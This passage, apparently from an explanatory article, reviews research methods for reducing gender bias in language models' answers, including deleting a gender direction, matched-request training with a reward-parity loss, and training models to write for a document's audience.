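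The models kept most of their general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 2.8 points at the highest strength and changed by at most 0.6 points when the method deleted the component exactly. But the researchers tested removal only on film recommendations, in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also can't tell whether the direction stands for gender or for the topics that served as cues. If a woman has been discussing clothing design and then asks how a sewing machine's motor works, removing that direction might erase something the model needs for its answer.

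Chen and colleagues' dashboard gives users the same kind of control by letting them correct a model's guess about their gender. It depends on users suspecting that the guess has affected an answer, and they have little reason to suspect this when an answer simply leaves out a derivative.

### Training on matched requests

Demir and colleagues tried to change what the model learns in the first place. Let $x$ be the woman's version of a request and $x'$ the man's, and let $y$ and $y'$ be the model's answers to each. The most successful of their four methods swaps the gendered words in an answer, written $\tau(y)$, so that an answer to him reads as an answer to her. It then penalizes any difference in average reward between the two sets of answers:

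$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Each bracket compares answers to a single version of the request, so the reward model's constant bonus for men cancels out. The remainder measures whether the answers given to the woman would score as well as those given to the man if the same person had asked for both.

The model judges gave this method the highest scores for equal treatment, and the model became about as helpful as it did with ordinary training. The method slowed the growth of the differences but didn't stop it. When the researchers trained on the more ordinary mixture of requests, the gap on yes-or-no decisions ended up as large as it was without the method. The model also got fewer questions right when the correct answer depended on gender or race.

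A more direct method, which trained the model to choose the same next word for both versions, did well on multiple-choice tests but worse in free writing. Asked about the role of a "male change management executive", a model trained this way listed risk management and performance among his duties. For a female executive, it listed gender inclusion instead and added that women have "better listening skills". The two answers began almost identically but became more different as they went on.

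Even the best method equalizes only rewards, so it can miss differences in the explanations themselves. If the reward model gives the same score to an answer that explains the mechanism and a friendly answer that leaves it out, the penalty is zero and training doesn't correct the difference. The method would suit this question better if the reward checked for each required step.

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* reports that training on supervised examples controlled bias in Llama 3.1 8B, but training on preferred and rejected answers did not. The researchers contrast teaching a model which of two answers is better with teaching it to satisfy an explicit requirement. Including the mechanism in an explanation, whoever asks, is such a requirement, so carefully written examples may be a good first remedy to try.

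Researchers could extend matched training to writing style by pairing a hedged question with a direct one. They wouldn't need to swap gendered words in the answers, because either answer would fit either question. Demir and colleagues describe a related approach that trains a model to answer a request containing a distracting cue as it would answer a clean version without the cue. This works for a name, which a researcher can delete, but no request can be stripped of style. Using the direct version as the clean one would make the style more common among men the standard, though this matters less if the training copies only the content of the answer and not its tone.

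Van Koevering and Field favour training models to write for a document's audience instead of matching the style of the request. An email to a professor should suit the professor, however tentatively the student asked for it. They haven't trained a model to do this, but they think models could learn it because the replies in their experiment were already about equally polite regardless of how polite the request was.

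The proposal suits letters better than explanations. When a woman asks why the current leads the voltage, she is the audience, so the model still has to work out how much she knows. It can do this from what she has told it or by asking her.
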